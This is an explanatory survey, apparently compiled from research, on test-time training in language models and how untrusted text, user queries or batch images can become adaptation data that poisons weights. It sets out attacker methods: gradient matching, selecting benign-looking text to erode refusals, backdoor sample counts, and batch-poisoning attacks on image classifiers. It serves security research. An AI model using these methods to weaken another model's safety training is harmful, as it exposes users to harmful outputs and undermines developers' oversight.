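# Untrusted inputs becoming training data in language models that train at test time

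## How a language model trains on the text it reads

Test-time training is a group of methods that update some of a machine-learning model's weights while people use it, by training the model on whatever inputs it receives, which for a language model means text. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how the model turns input into output. Developers normally set them during training and don't change them after release.

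Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about dishwashers. The assistant's software feeds the page to the model, measures how well the model predicted each word, and adjusts a small part of the weights so that the model would predict the page slightly better a second time. When the user then asks about travel insurance, the model answers using the adjusted weights. The dishwasher page has become training data, although neither the user nor the company behind the assistant has looked at it.

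With ordinary prompting, the page would affect only the context, the text the model has in front of it as it writes. A language model uses its context through attention, in which the computation at each position draws on the positions before it. Once the page and everything written in response to it leave the context, their influence ends, because the weights have not changed. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider assistants that work over browsing traces, long documents and months of dialogue. They observe that a model with frozen weights can re-read such material at every step but can never internalise it.

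Text in the context can do harm even when the weights stay fixed. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. With test-time training, the same page also changes the weights, and that change can persist after the page has left the context. A model's adaptation data is the text it uses to compute an update. Any part of that data that the operator did not write or check is untrusted input. An attacker poisons the model by choosing untrusted input that will make the trained model behave as the attacker wants.

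### Losses, gradient steps and adapters

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came:

ℓₜ(W) = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; W)

Here W stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. If the model gave a token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; if it gave the token a probability of one hundredth, the loss is 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text, so it is lower the better the model predicts the text.

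The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction, W ← W − η∇ℓ(W), where the learning rate η sets the distance. Developers build a language model by repeating this step over an enormous body of text. The next token in the text serves as the correct answer, so no human has to label the text, and the step works just as well on a stranger's web page. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, point out that every token of a prompt supplies the same training signal that developers used to build the model.

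Changing all the weights for each input would be slow and could damage what the model has already learned. Most methods therefore train only a small part of the model, called the fast weights, and freeze the rest. The fast weights are often an adapter made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. If the frozen matrix is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so training changes only 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until the first gradient step. Because the original weights stay frozen, deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly.

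An attacker usually hopes to undo safety training, which takes place before release and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) names the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Constitutional AI replaces many of those judgements with ones a model makes using written principles. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. All three methods store their results in the model's weights, so a later change to the weights can in principle weaken the safety training.

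Researchers measure the weakening by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request on one try and give a harmful answer on the next. ASR@10 accounts for this by counting an attack as successful if at least one of ten sampled answers is harmful. Antonelli and colleagues prefer it because they consider a single harmful answer a failure.

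The gap between the two measures depends on how the harmful answers are spread across requests. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran adversarial conversations against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with its weights fixed. Of the single sampled answers, 14.3% were harmful, and ASR@10 was 20%. If every request had carried the same 14.3% risk on each independent try, ASR@10 would have been about 79%, so the harmful answers must have clustered on a minority of requests. Figures from different papers are hard to compare because the judge is usually another language model and the rules for judging vary. Antonelli and colleagues had their judge label answers safe or unsafe, while Feng, Qu and colleagues had theirs score each answer from 1 to 10 and counted 7 or more as a successful attack.

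### The general form and its history

Antonelli and colleagues write the whole family of methods in one line:

θ′ = T(θ, D; λ)

A training procedure T uses adaptation data D to turn the model's old weights θ into new weights θ′, with settings λ such as the learning rate and the number of steps. In the standard version, the model answers with θ′ and then returns to θ. The provider fixes T and λ, but an attacker can influence the update through D.

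Test-time training in language modelling grew out of an older method called dynamic evaluation, which *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) traces to work by Mikolov that Krause later extended. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) presents the method as a remedy for networks that fail to exploit recurring patterns in the text they have already read. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019), the model predicts a segment of text, takes a gradient step on its loss for that segment, and uses the updated weights to predict the next one. Because each prediction comes before the gradient step, the model is never scored on text it has already trained on.

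The term "test-time training" comes from computer vision, where researchers now mostly say "test-time adaptation". In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted image classifiers to cope with blur, noise and bad weather that were absent from their training pictures. New pictures have no labels, so they gave the classifier a side task whose answer the software knows. The software rotated each picture by a multiple of 90 degrees, and the network predicted the rotation. Ten gradient steps on this task adjusted the layers it shares with the main task, and the network then classified the picture. The standard version discarded the new weights after each prediction. An online version took one step per picture and kept the new weights, which often improved accuracy much further when the pictures shared the same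 kind of damage. Both versions were meant to improve accuracy, and the paper did not consider who supplies the pictures.

Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, describe a language model's updated parameters as "memory in weights". In their view, the distinction between putting text in the context and training on it blurs, because both condition the model on tokens it has already seen. The field has grown quickly since then. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on weight updates during deployment, most under the older name of test-time adaptation.

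### Next-token training on the context

The most direct method trains the model on the text in its context, using the next-token loss. Tandon and colleagues call their version TTT-E2E, for "end-to-end", and explain it using a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with all its attention removed. This model can predict a token only from the one immediately before it. If it takes a gradient step after each token it reads, traces of the earlier text accumulate in its weights and serve as a memory.

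A step after every token is slow, and a single odd token can throw the weights off. The full method therefore groups tokens into mini-batches of size b and takes one step for each:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the b tokens of mini-batch i. Tandon and colleagues set b to about a thousand tokens (1K), so the model takes 128 gradient steps over a context of 128K tokens. They also restore attention, but only over a sliding window of the most recent 8K tokens. The window has to be at least as long as a mini-batch, since otherwise the model would lose access to text it had not yet written into its weights. Text from before the window affects the answer mainly through the weights.

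A Transformer consists of repeated blocks, each with an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. TTT-E2E updates only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks, because updating the attention, normalisation and embedding layers made training unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP, which stays fixed to preserve what the model learned before. In a 24-block model, updating one or three blocks gave too little storage for long contexts. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve was hardly better.

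TTT-E2E needs starting weights W₀ that predict well once the updates begin, whereas ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well without further updates. Its developers find these weights by meta-learning, which simulates on each training text the updates the model will make at test time. An inner loop takes gradient steps through the text, and an outer loop adjusts W₀ to lower the model's losses along the way. The outer loop must differentiate through the inner steps, taking gradients of gradients, which made training 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary Transformer at a context of 8K tokens. In the toy model, updates from ordinary starting weights barely improved on no updates, while the same updates from meta-learned weights came close to full attention. At full scale, with 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E kept its advantage in loss over full attention up to 128K tokens and processed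 a context of that length 2.7 times faster.

Such updates appear to store a text's general character more than its details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in a 128K-token text, full attention retrieved it 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6%. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tried plain dynamic evaluation on current open models, without meta-learning and at one step per 128 tokens. Over a book, next-token loss fell by 5–8% in models with standard attention. It fell by less than 1% in hybrid models, most of whose attention layers already keep a running state that adapts to the text. Yet when Saka cut the context to its last 2K tokens and asked questions about the whole document, training on the document beforehand recovered none of the lost accuracy. Saka concludes that the weights had picked up style and vocabulary. This somewhat eases the concern that an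 attacker could plant facts, but does less to ease the concern that one could plant a way of responding, such as a readiness to comply. Saka's result also covers only a single light pass over a document, and an attacker may be able to arrange for more.

TTT-E2E also trains on its own output. Whenever the tokens it generates fill a mini-batch, the model takes a gradient step on them and continues with the updated weights. Tandon and colleagues tested this by having the model continue 8K-token passages from books for another 8K tokens, and found the results reasonable on a limited check. A document that influences the model's answer can therefore enter the training data twice, first as the original text and then through the text the model generates.

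### Layers that learn to link keys and values

Another family of methods leaves the words aside and trains on the model's internal vectors. Inside each layer, fixed projections turn every token into a key, a value and a query. Attention stores all the keys and values and looks them up again later. A key–value layer instead has a small network f, whose fast weights W learn at test time to produce each value from its key:

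W ← W − η∇‖f(k; W) − v‖²

The layer then runs the query q through the updated network and passes the output f(q; W) to the rest of the model. To save time, current designs update the network once per chunk of tokens. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the projections that make the keys and values as slow weights, which are trained in advance and stay fixed in use. The fast weights change with each chunk and return to their learned starting point between sequences. An outsider's text therefore determines what goes into the fast weights, but only through projections that the developer trained.

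*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically that such a layer amounts to a learned form of linear attention, a relative of ordinary attention that keeps a running sum over past tokens and needs less compute. The paper also gives good reasons to doubt developers' usual description of the layer as a memory that stores key-value pairs and retrieves them. Liu and colleagues retrained models with the sign of the update reversed, so that each step worsened the fit between keys and values, and the language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Using keys in place of queries did no harm either. Extra update steps on an existing model improved the fit but worsened its performance on the task.

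If that is right, a weight change in one of these layers is more like a running summary of the context than like fine-tuning, so security findings about one may not apply to the other. Liu and colleagues exclude end-to-end methods such as TTT-E2E from their analysis.

In-Place TTT brings the key–value idea to models that already exist. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, add no new layer. They take the last matrix of the MLP, the down-projection, and let it double as the fast weights. For each chunk the update is

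W ← W + ηV̂ᵀZ

where Z holds the activations that enter the matrix and V̂ holds targets computed from the token embeddings. The targets include information about the tokens that follow, which ties the update to next-token prediction; earlier designs had the layer reconstruct the current token. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. At each document boundary the weights return to their pre-trained values, so that one document does not leak into the next. The model does need a further round of training before it can use the updates. With the same extra training, Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 78.7% with In-Place TTT and 74.3% without it on RULER, a synthetic test of long-context skills, at 64K tokens.

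Other groups have had less success with In-Place TTT. When Ouyang and colleagues matched the data and computing power, the method did not improve on the released models on RULER. Their own variant uses the model's next internal state as the target, replaces the gradient steps at test time with a single regression over the prompt, solved exactly, and restores the old weights after each answer. Wu and colleagues tested In-Place TTT on questions about long chat histories, where it raised accuracy only from 33.4% to 33.6%. They attribute the small gain to the method writing every chunk into the weights with equal strength. Accuracy rose to 37.8% when they strengthened the writes from chunks that held the answer, and fell from 34.8% to 29.6% when they strengthened the writes from irrelevant chunks. Irrelevant text written into the weights can therefore make answers worse, even when nobody intends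 harm.

### Training an adapter on surprising inputs

*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TLM, a method for fitting a general model to a specialist field, such as medicine or agriculture, when the operator has users' questions but no correct answers. TLM trains a LoRA adapter to lower the perplexity of the questions, in the hope that a model that predicts the questions better will also answer them better. Hu and colleagues found that lower perplexity on the questions tended to accompany better answers.

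The method does not treat all inputs alike. Hu and colleagues noticed that training on text the model already predicted well contributed little and sometimes hurt, so they weight each input x by its perplexity P(x):

S(x) = λ · P(x)/P₀ if P(x) > P₀, and 0 otherwise

This formula is a simplified but equivalent form of theirs. They set λ to 0.1 and the threshold P₀ to e³, or about 20. The model skips an input with a perplexity of 15, gives one of 40 a weight of 0.2, and gives one of 200 a weight of 1. On geography questions, training raised the overlap score between Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers and the reference answers from 0.25 to 0.32. In a comparison on school mathematics, training the adapter preserved the model's general abilities better than training all the weights. An online variant, which updates the adapter once per hundred inputs while the model is answering, also improved the scores.

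The weighting rule gives the most weight to text that is most surprising to the model, regardless of its source. A page written by an attacker can therefore get the same weight as a page of unfamiliar agricultural terms.

Feng, Qu and colleagues moved TLM into a chat service. The adapter starts each conversation at zero. On every turn the model answers the user's query with the adapter as it stands, and the service then takes one step on the query:

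φₜ = U(φₜ₋₁, qₜ)

In this formula, φₜ is the adapter after turn t, qₜ is the query and U is the update rule. The model's replies enter the conversation history but not the training data. Each query is both a request to answer now and training data for later turns, so a user who chooses the queries steers how the adapter changes throughout the conversation.

### Who writes the data, and how long the update lasts

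Some methods have the model produce its own adaptation data. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) lists two kinds. The first is a pseudo-label, a training target chosen by majority vote among the model's answers and used in place of the correct answer. The second is a self-edit, training text that a model writes for its own update. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) describes training a LoRA adapter on a model's attempts at a problem before the model gives its final answer. *Online Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines adapters that a server trains on the requests it receives and the responses it returns. If several users share such an adapter, each user's requests help train the adapter that the others use.

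Self-written data is not out of an outsider's reach, since the model composes it after reading someone's prompt or document.

| Who writes the adaptation data | How the text gets there | Where it can occur |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Types prompts or supplies worked examples | TLM in a chat service |
| A document's author | Publishes or sends a text that the user asks about | TTT-E2E, In-Place TTT |
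| A tool or website | Returns search results or program output during a task | Any method that trains on an agent's full context |
| Other users | Send requests to a service that trains one shared adapter | Adapters trained on served requests |
| The model itself | Generates answers, reasoning, pseudo-labels or self-edits | TTT-E2E on its decoded tokens; self-edit methods |

The damage a bad update can do also depends on when the system discards it. An episodic reset restores the original weights after each answer or input sequence. This policy keeps updates for the shortest time, but a sequence can be long. If an agent's whole working transcript counts as one sequence of 128K tokens, a page it read at the start can influence everything it does until the end. A session-persistent update lasts across turns until the conversation ends. A cumulative update carries over between sessions, for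 one user or for all users, until someone removes it.

| Policy | How long the update lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic reset | One answer or one input sequence | In-Place TTT, which resets at document boundaries |
| Session-persistent update | One conversation | The chat service of Feng, Qu and colleagues |
| Cumulative update | Indefinitely, across sessions | A shared adapter that a provider never resets |

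## How an update on one text changes the answer to another

Training the model on a web page or a prompt helps an attacker only if it changes how the model answers something else. Whether it does depends on the gradients of the two texts, and the relation is easy to derive for a single small update step.

### The first-order rule

Let A be the text the model trains on and B an answer it might give to a later request. The next-token loss of A, summed over its tokens, is −log p(A). A gradient step of size η therefore moves the weights to

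W′ = W + η∇log p(A; W)

When the weights change slightly, the log-probability of B changes by about the inner product of that change with B's own gradient. Putting in the step above gives

log p(B; W′) − log p(B; W) ≈ η ⟨∇log p(A; W), ∇log p(B; W)⟩

The inner product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The sum includes only the fast weights, because the others stay fixed. If the inner product is positive, the step that makes A more likely also makes B more likely. If it is negative, training on A makes B less likely. If it is zero, B stays about as likely as before, either because the two texts depend on different weights or because the effects of the weight changes on B cancel out.

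Ordinary training shows a similar pattern. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examines how animal-welfare advocates' edits to Wikipedia affect a model trained on the edited pages. The study traced the influence of 236 training documents through all of training and ranked them by their influence on the model's answers to 80 questions about animal welfare. In each of five runs, the ten most influential documents were all advocates' edits. On general questions about the same subjects, the edits ranked no higher than expected by chance.

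### A model with two weights

Suppose a model either complies with a request or refuses it, and represents each text as a pair of numbers x. It complies with probability σ(w·x), where w is the model's weights and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the score w·x into a probability. If the weights are (−3, 1) and the request is (1, 1), the score is −3 + 1 = −2, so the model complies with probability 0.119.

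The model now takes one training step of size 0.5 towards complying with a different text that has the same features, (1, 1). The gradient of the log-probability of complying is (1 − p)x, or 0.881 × (1, 1). The weights become (−2.56, 1.44), the score of the original request rises to −1.12, and the probability of complying with that request roughly doubles, from 0.119 to 0.246.

The same kind of step on the text (1, −1) moves the weights slightly further, to (−2.51, 0.51). But the request has the same value for both features, so the rise in one weight cancels the fall in the other. The inner product of the two gradients is zero, and the request's score stays at −2 and its probability at 0.119.

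The gradient for *refusing* the text (1, 1) has a negative inner product with the gradient for complying, so a step along it lowers the probability of compliance from 0.119 to 0.107. This change is much smaller than the rise to 0.246 because the gradient shrinks as the trained outcome becomes more likely, and the model already gave refusal a high probability. In a model that usually refuses, one example of compliance therefore changes the probability of compliance more than another example of refusal does.

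### Where the approximation fails

For the step on the similar text, the rule predicts a new probability of 0.259, close to the true 0.246. For a step ten times as large, it predicts 279, while the true probability is 0.999. The rule treats both gradients as constant, but they change as the weights move.

Repeated steps cause the same trouble more gradually. Feng, Qu and colleagues extend the rule to a conversation by adding up the effects of the separate updates:

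log p(B; φ_T) − log p(B; φ₀) ≈ Σ ⟨Δφₜ, ∇log p(B; φ₀)⟩

φₜ is the adapter after turn t, and Δφₜ is its change at that turn. The formula motivated the multi-turn attack. It uses B's gradient at the starting weights at every turn, so it becomes less reliable as the adapter moves away from those weights.

The rule also assumes plain gradient steps, but most training software uses an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, and its first step moves every weight by about the same distance. Suppose text A has the gradient (3, 1) and answer B has (−1, 3). Their inner product is zero, so a plain step on A leaves B's probability unchanged. Adam's first step on A moves both weights up equally, which makes B more likely.

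In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write texts that would change another model in a chosen way, and scored each text by its effect on the target. The method worked reliably only when they accounted for Adam in the scores. It did much worse when they assumed a single plain gradient step, which reduces the score to the inner product above.

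The inner product is a simpler version of the influence function, which Koh and Liang applied to deep learning in 2017. An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one training example had counted for more. Between the two gradients it inserts H⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, to account for how the rest of the training data would pull the weights back. A test-time update doesn't retrain the model on its old data, so this correction is less relevant.

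Evidence is mixed on how far to trust such estimates. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, found that simple first-order approximations matched or beat standard influence functions at finding the data behind unintended behaviour, and ran over 20 times faster. But according to *Delta-Influence*, leading influence estimates often fail to trace a poisoned model's odd behaviour to the poisoned examples. The rule predicts the direction of a small update's effect better than its size.

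### From a prompt to a reply

The two-weight model was trained to comply, so each training text came with a target reply. A next-token update on a user's prompt has no target reply. It makes the prompt itself more likely, and separate evidence is needed to show any effect on the reply.

Hu and colleagues, whose TLM method trains on questions alone, explicitly assume this transfer. They assume that when a question and its answer match closely in meaning, their gradients have a non-negative inner product. They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on 400 batches, each of 50 question–answer pairs from specialist fields. The inner product was non-negative in 98.75% of the batches and averaged +5.60. Individual pairs may still have had negative products, since a batch can have a non-negative product even if some of its pairs do not.

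This is good evidence that training on a question helps the model produce a correct answer. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because a harmful request has two kinds of well-matched reply. A refusal is as much on topic as a harmful answer, and training on the request could make both more likely. What matters to the attacker is the change in the odds between them:

η ⟨∇log p(A), ∇log p(harmful answer) − ∇log p(refusal)⟩

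The finding on matched pairs does not determine the sign of this quantity. An attacker who can submit example replies along with prompts has an easier task, because the update then trains the model directly on the kind of answer the attacker wants.

### The attacker's problem

Suppose an attacker wants the model to give answer B and can choose the adaptation data D. In the notation of the general form, the task is to

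maximise log p(B; θ′) over D, where θ′ = T(θ, D; λ)

The attacker faces one optimization nested inside another. In the inner one, the provider's training procedure T lowers the model's loss on D. In the outer one, the attacker chooses D and has to judge each candidate by the model that results from training on it. In pretraining, an exact test of one candidate requires a whole training run. A test-time update takes only a few steps, so an attacker with a copy of the model can test candidates with little compute.

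Antonelli and colleagues study an attacker who supplies a small set of training examples. They call it intractable to optimize the examples jointly, so they draw five at random from a dataset instead.

Research on images produced a shortcut called gradient matching. The attacker looks for data whose gradient points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's own goal:

minimise 1 − cos(∇ℓ(D; θ), ∇ℓ(B; θ)) over D

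The cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two gradients. By the first-order rule, if those lengths are fixed, a step on D helps B most when the gradients point in the same direction. Geiping and colleagues used this measure in 2020 to poison image classifiers. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, describe a similar history in dataset distillation, which condenses a large set of training images into a few synthetic ones. Work on distillation began in 2018 with the full nested problem and later turned to gradient matching because it took less compute.

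In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) show how much an attacker can control an image classifier's answers by altering its training pictures. They trained a small classifier on 45,000 pictures in ten classes. For each trial, they picked a test picture and a class they wanted the model to assign to it. They used influence functions to find the 100 most useful training pictures, 0.2% of the total, and the pixel changes that would help most. After one more round of training on the altered pictures, the chosen class had become more likely in all 2,000 trials, by 23 percentage points on average. It was the model's top choice in 37% of trials, up from 10% before, when the rate was 10% because each of the ten classes took a turn as the target. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

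### Why text is harder than images

An optimizer can change a pixel's brightness gradually, but it can change text only by replacing whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token messages. Nguyen and colleagues point out that finding the readable text with the best-matching gradient is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. *TIGER* (2026), which concerns reconstructing private text from gradients, notes that direct optimization often scales poorly to large language models for the same reason.

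Approximate solutions exist. Nguyen and colleagues optimize the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model, and repeatedly convert them back into text with low perplexity. They do this to produce training data where real examples are scarce or private. Starting from 5 to 50 real examples, they generated 100 synthetic ones that trained classifiers up to 32.4% better than the real examples did. *Winter Soldier* (2025) applies gradient matching to poisoning by crafting pretraining text to imitate the gradient of a secret sequence that never appears in the data.

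Rosser and colleagues had much less success with text than with images. They trained a language model of only 8 million parameters on children's stories and tried to make it predict one animal's name in place of another's. They changed about 19 tokens in each of 100 stories, and the sample they print is visibly garbled. The chosen animal usually became more likely, but the model's prediction flipped at only about 0.1% of positions. In a separate test on simple ciphers, the method worked poorly when the model was confident of the correct answer and worked best when it amplified what the model had already learned.

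An attacker may also not know which gradients to match. Fendley, Staley and colleagues note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. But the user of a chat service typically doesn't know the weights or the learning rate. Even if the base model is public, the adapter may have changed since the conversation began. Attacks can transfer between models, but the transfer was weak and uneven in Rosser and colleagues' image experiments.

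Other text in the stream dilutes the attack further. TTT-E2E averages the gradient over about a thousand tokens before each step, so a planted passage of 100 tokens contributes about a tenth of the average. The rest comes from text that the attacker may never see and whose gradient may point the other way. This dilution doesn't occur when users attack their own chat session, if every query there gets its own step.

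### Selecting text instead of writing it

An attacker can rank existing texts instead of searching over tokens. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for harmless examples whose gradients or internal representations resembled those of harmful ones. According to a summary by Feng, Qu and colleagues, fine-tuning on these examples can substantially increase a model's compliance with harmful requests. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) also compares candidates' gradients with a chosen direction when poisoning data for ordinary fine-tuning.

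Selected text reads naturally because people wrote it for other purposes, so a filter that looks for harmful content may let it through. Ranking by gradient still requires a model to compute the gradients with. Fine-tuning usually takes many more steps than a test-time update, so the effect may not be the same size at test time.

### How many poisoned texts it takes

An attacker who can show the model the desired behaviour directly may need only a modest number of texts. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in documents that taught a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, which in this case was producing gibberish. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough.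 For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. The same held when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Poisoning researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The number may matter more partly because, by the first-order rule, clean text whose gradient has an inner product near zero with the backdoor's does little to undo the backdoor, however much clean text there is.

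The figure of 250 is not a threshold for test-time training, which uses different learning rates and, in the prompt-only case, includes no example of the desired reply. Souly and colleagues' secondary finding that the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them may be more relevant. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data for the attack to work, but they leave this for further study. If they are right, each of an attacker's messages would have more effect on a service that takes one step per message than on one that groups messages into batches.

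### Text written for a chosen weight change

Thrush and colleagues have come closest to solving the outer problem for text. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles, rewarding each paraphrase for its effect on the weights of GPT-2, an older, smaller language model. After GPT-2 had trained on 98,304 of the paraphrases, the signs of the changes in a 21 × 21 patch of its weights formed a QR code that a phone could scan. In a smaller experiment, where the weight changes formed the number 67, the paraphrases still looked like normal rewordings. Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use this control for subtle poisoning.

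Their setting favors the attacker, who knows the weights and the optimizer, writes all the training data and gets 96 gradient steps. The closest work on test-time training itself, MASS (2026) by Kaya and Rui, has a benign purpose. A model writes its own training text at test time, and a nested optimization teaches it to write text that improves its answers. As of early December 2026, no published work appears to optimize text to produce a chosen weight update in a deployed test-time training system. The attacks that researchers have tested on language models use ordinary prompts, randomly drawn examples or queries written by another model, so their success rates may understate what an attacker could achieve by optimizing the text.

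## Poisoned images in models that adapt at test time

Researchers began attacking test-time updates in image classifiers in 2023, before anyone attacked them in language models. These classifiers usually adapt to a batch of images at once, and a batch can include images from different people. An attacker who submits a few of the images can therefore change how the classifier labels someone else's image without altering it.

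Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which are public test sets of ordinary photographs with artificial noise, blur, fog and similar damage added. They have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, respectively.

### How one image affects another

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network on a steady scale. If an image produces the value h in one channel of such a layer, the layer outputs

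z = γ(h − μ)/s + β

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's values, and γ and β are weights learned in training. An ordinary classifier uses the μ and s stored from its training data. Fog or noise in the images shifts the channel's values, so the stored statistics no longer fit, and many adaptation methods recompute μ and s from the current batch. This usually improves accuracy, but it makes the output for each image depend on all the other images in the batch.

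Suppose an attacker submits ten of the 200 images in a batch. Those ten have a value of 10, while the values of the other 190 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the whole batch becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation 2.39. With γ = 1 and β = 0, a clean image with a value of 2 now comes out at 0.63 instead of 2. A deep network repeats this at every normalisation layer.

A gradient update provides a separate route. TENT, a widely used method from 2020, minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over the batch:

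H = −Σ p_c log p_c

The sum runs over the classes, and p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is low when the model is confident, and it is computed from the model's own probabilities, so TENT needs no labels. TENT takes a gradient step on γ and β and leaves the other weights unchanged.

With two classes, let a be the score for the first class and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) its probability. The downhill direction for the score is then

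−dH/da = a · p(1 − p)

This push has the same sign as the score a, so an image's own contribution to the step always strengthens the class the model already prefers, whether or not that class is correct. The push is 0.118 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.0005 at a score of 10, so a confident mistake hardly changes.

The two routes differ in how long their effects last. TENT recomputes μ and s for every batch, so an attacker's effect on them ends with that batch, but the changes to γ and β carry over. TENT usually makes its predictions before it applies each gradient step, so the step affects only later batches.

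Other methods combine the parts differently. Test-time batch normalisation (TeBN) only recomputes the statistics. Dynamic unsupervised adaptation (DUA) keeps a running average of them. Robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) resembles TENT but trains on pseudo-labels, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Online TTT is the version of Sun and colleagues' rotation method that keeps its new weights.

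| Method | What changes at test time | Gradient step | What later inputs inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeBN | μ and s, from each batch | No | Nothing |
| DUA | μ and s, as a running average | No | The running average |
| TENT, RPL | μ and s from each batch; γ and β | Yes | γ and β |
| Online TTT | The weights of the layers that both tasks share | Yes | Those weights |

### Changing the label of one chosen image

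*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the distribution invading attack (DIA). The attacker knows the model's current weights and can read the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might, but has no access to the training data. The main goal is to make the model give a chosen wrong label to one image the attacker has not altered.

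This is a nested problem like the one for text. Most adaptation methods take only one short gradient step per batch, so Wu and colleagues ignored the step and optimized the malicious images through the recomputed statistics alone. Their attacker therefore doesn't need to know which adaptation method the victim uses.

The tests covered six methods, with batches of 200 images. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images, or 5% of the batch, produced the attacker's chosen label in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on the method. Five images succeeded in 58% to 81% of trials. CIFAR-10-C was much harder to attack. A batch with 5% malicious images produced the chosen label in 23% to 26% of trials, and the attacker needed 20% of the batch to raise that to 83% to 93%.

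In these trials the malicious images could look like anything. When Wu and colleagues allowed only nearly invisible changes to ordinary pictures, the attack still succeeded almost every time on ImageNet-C with 32 images. They also tried to cause as many errors as possible across the batch. When 10% of the images were malicious, TENT's error rate on the other ImageNet-C images rose from 45% to 75%.

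These results are weak evidence about gradient updates, because the attack worked best on TeBN, which takes no gradient step, and somewhat less well on the methods that do. Wu and colleagues note that methods that adapt to one image at a time avoid the risk.

### Poisons made on a surrogate model

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker with much less access, who cannot see the model's weights, its outputs or other users' images. The attacker does know which adaptation method the model uses and has pictures similar to the model's training data. The attacker trains a surrogate, a separate model that stands in for the target, and uses it to prepare poisoned images in advance. These test-time poisoning attacks (TePA) are meant to lower the model's accuracy in general.

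The poisoned images depend on the adaptation method being attacked. Against TENT and RPL, Cong and colleagues used images that made the surrogate as uncertain as possible. Against TTT, they used images whose rotation the surrogate misjudged. The attack on DUA needed no surrogate, because images with random noise were enough.

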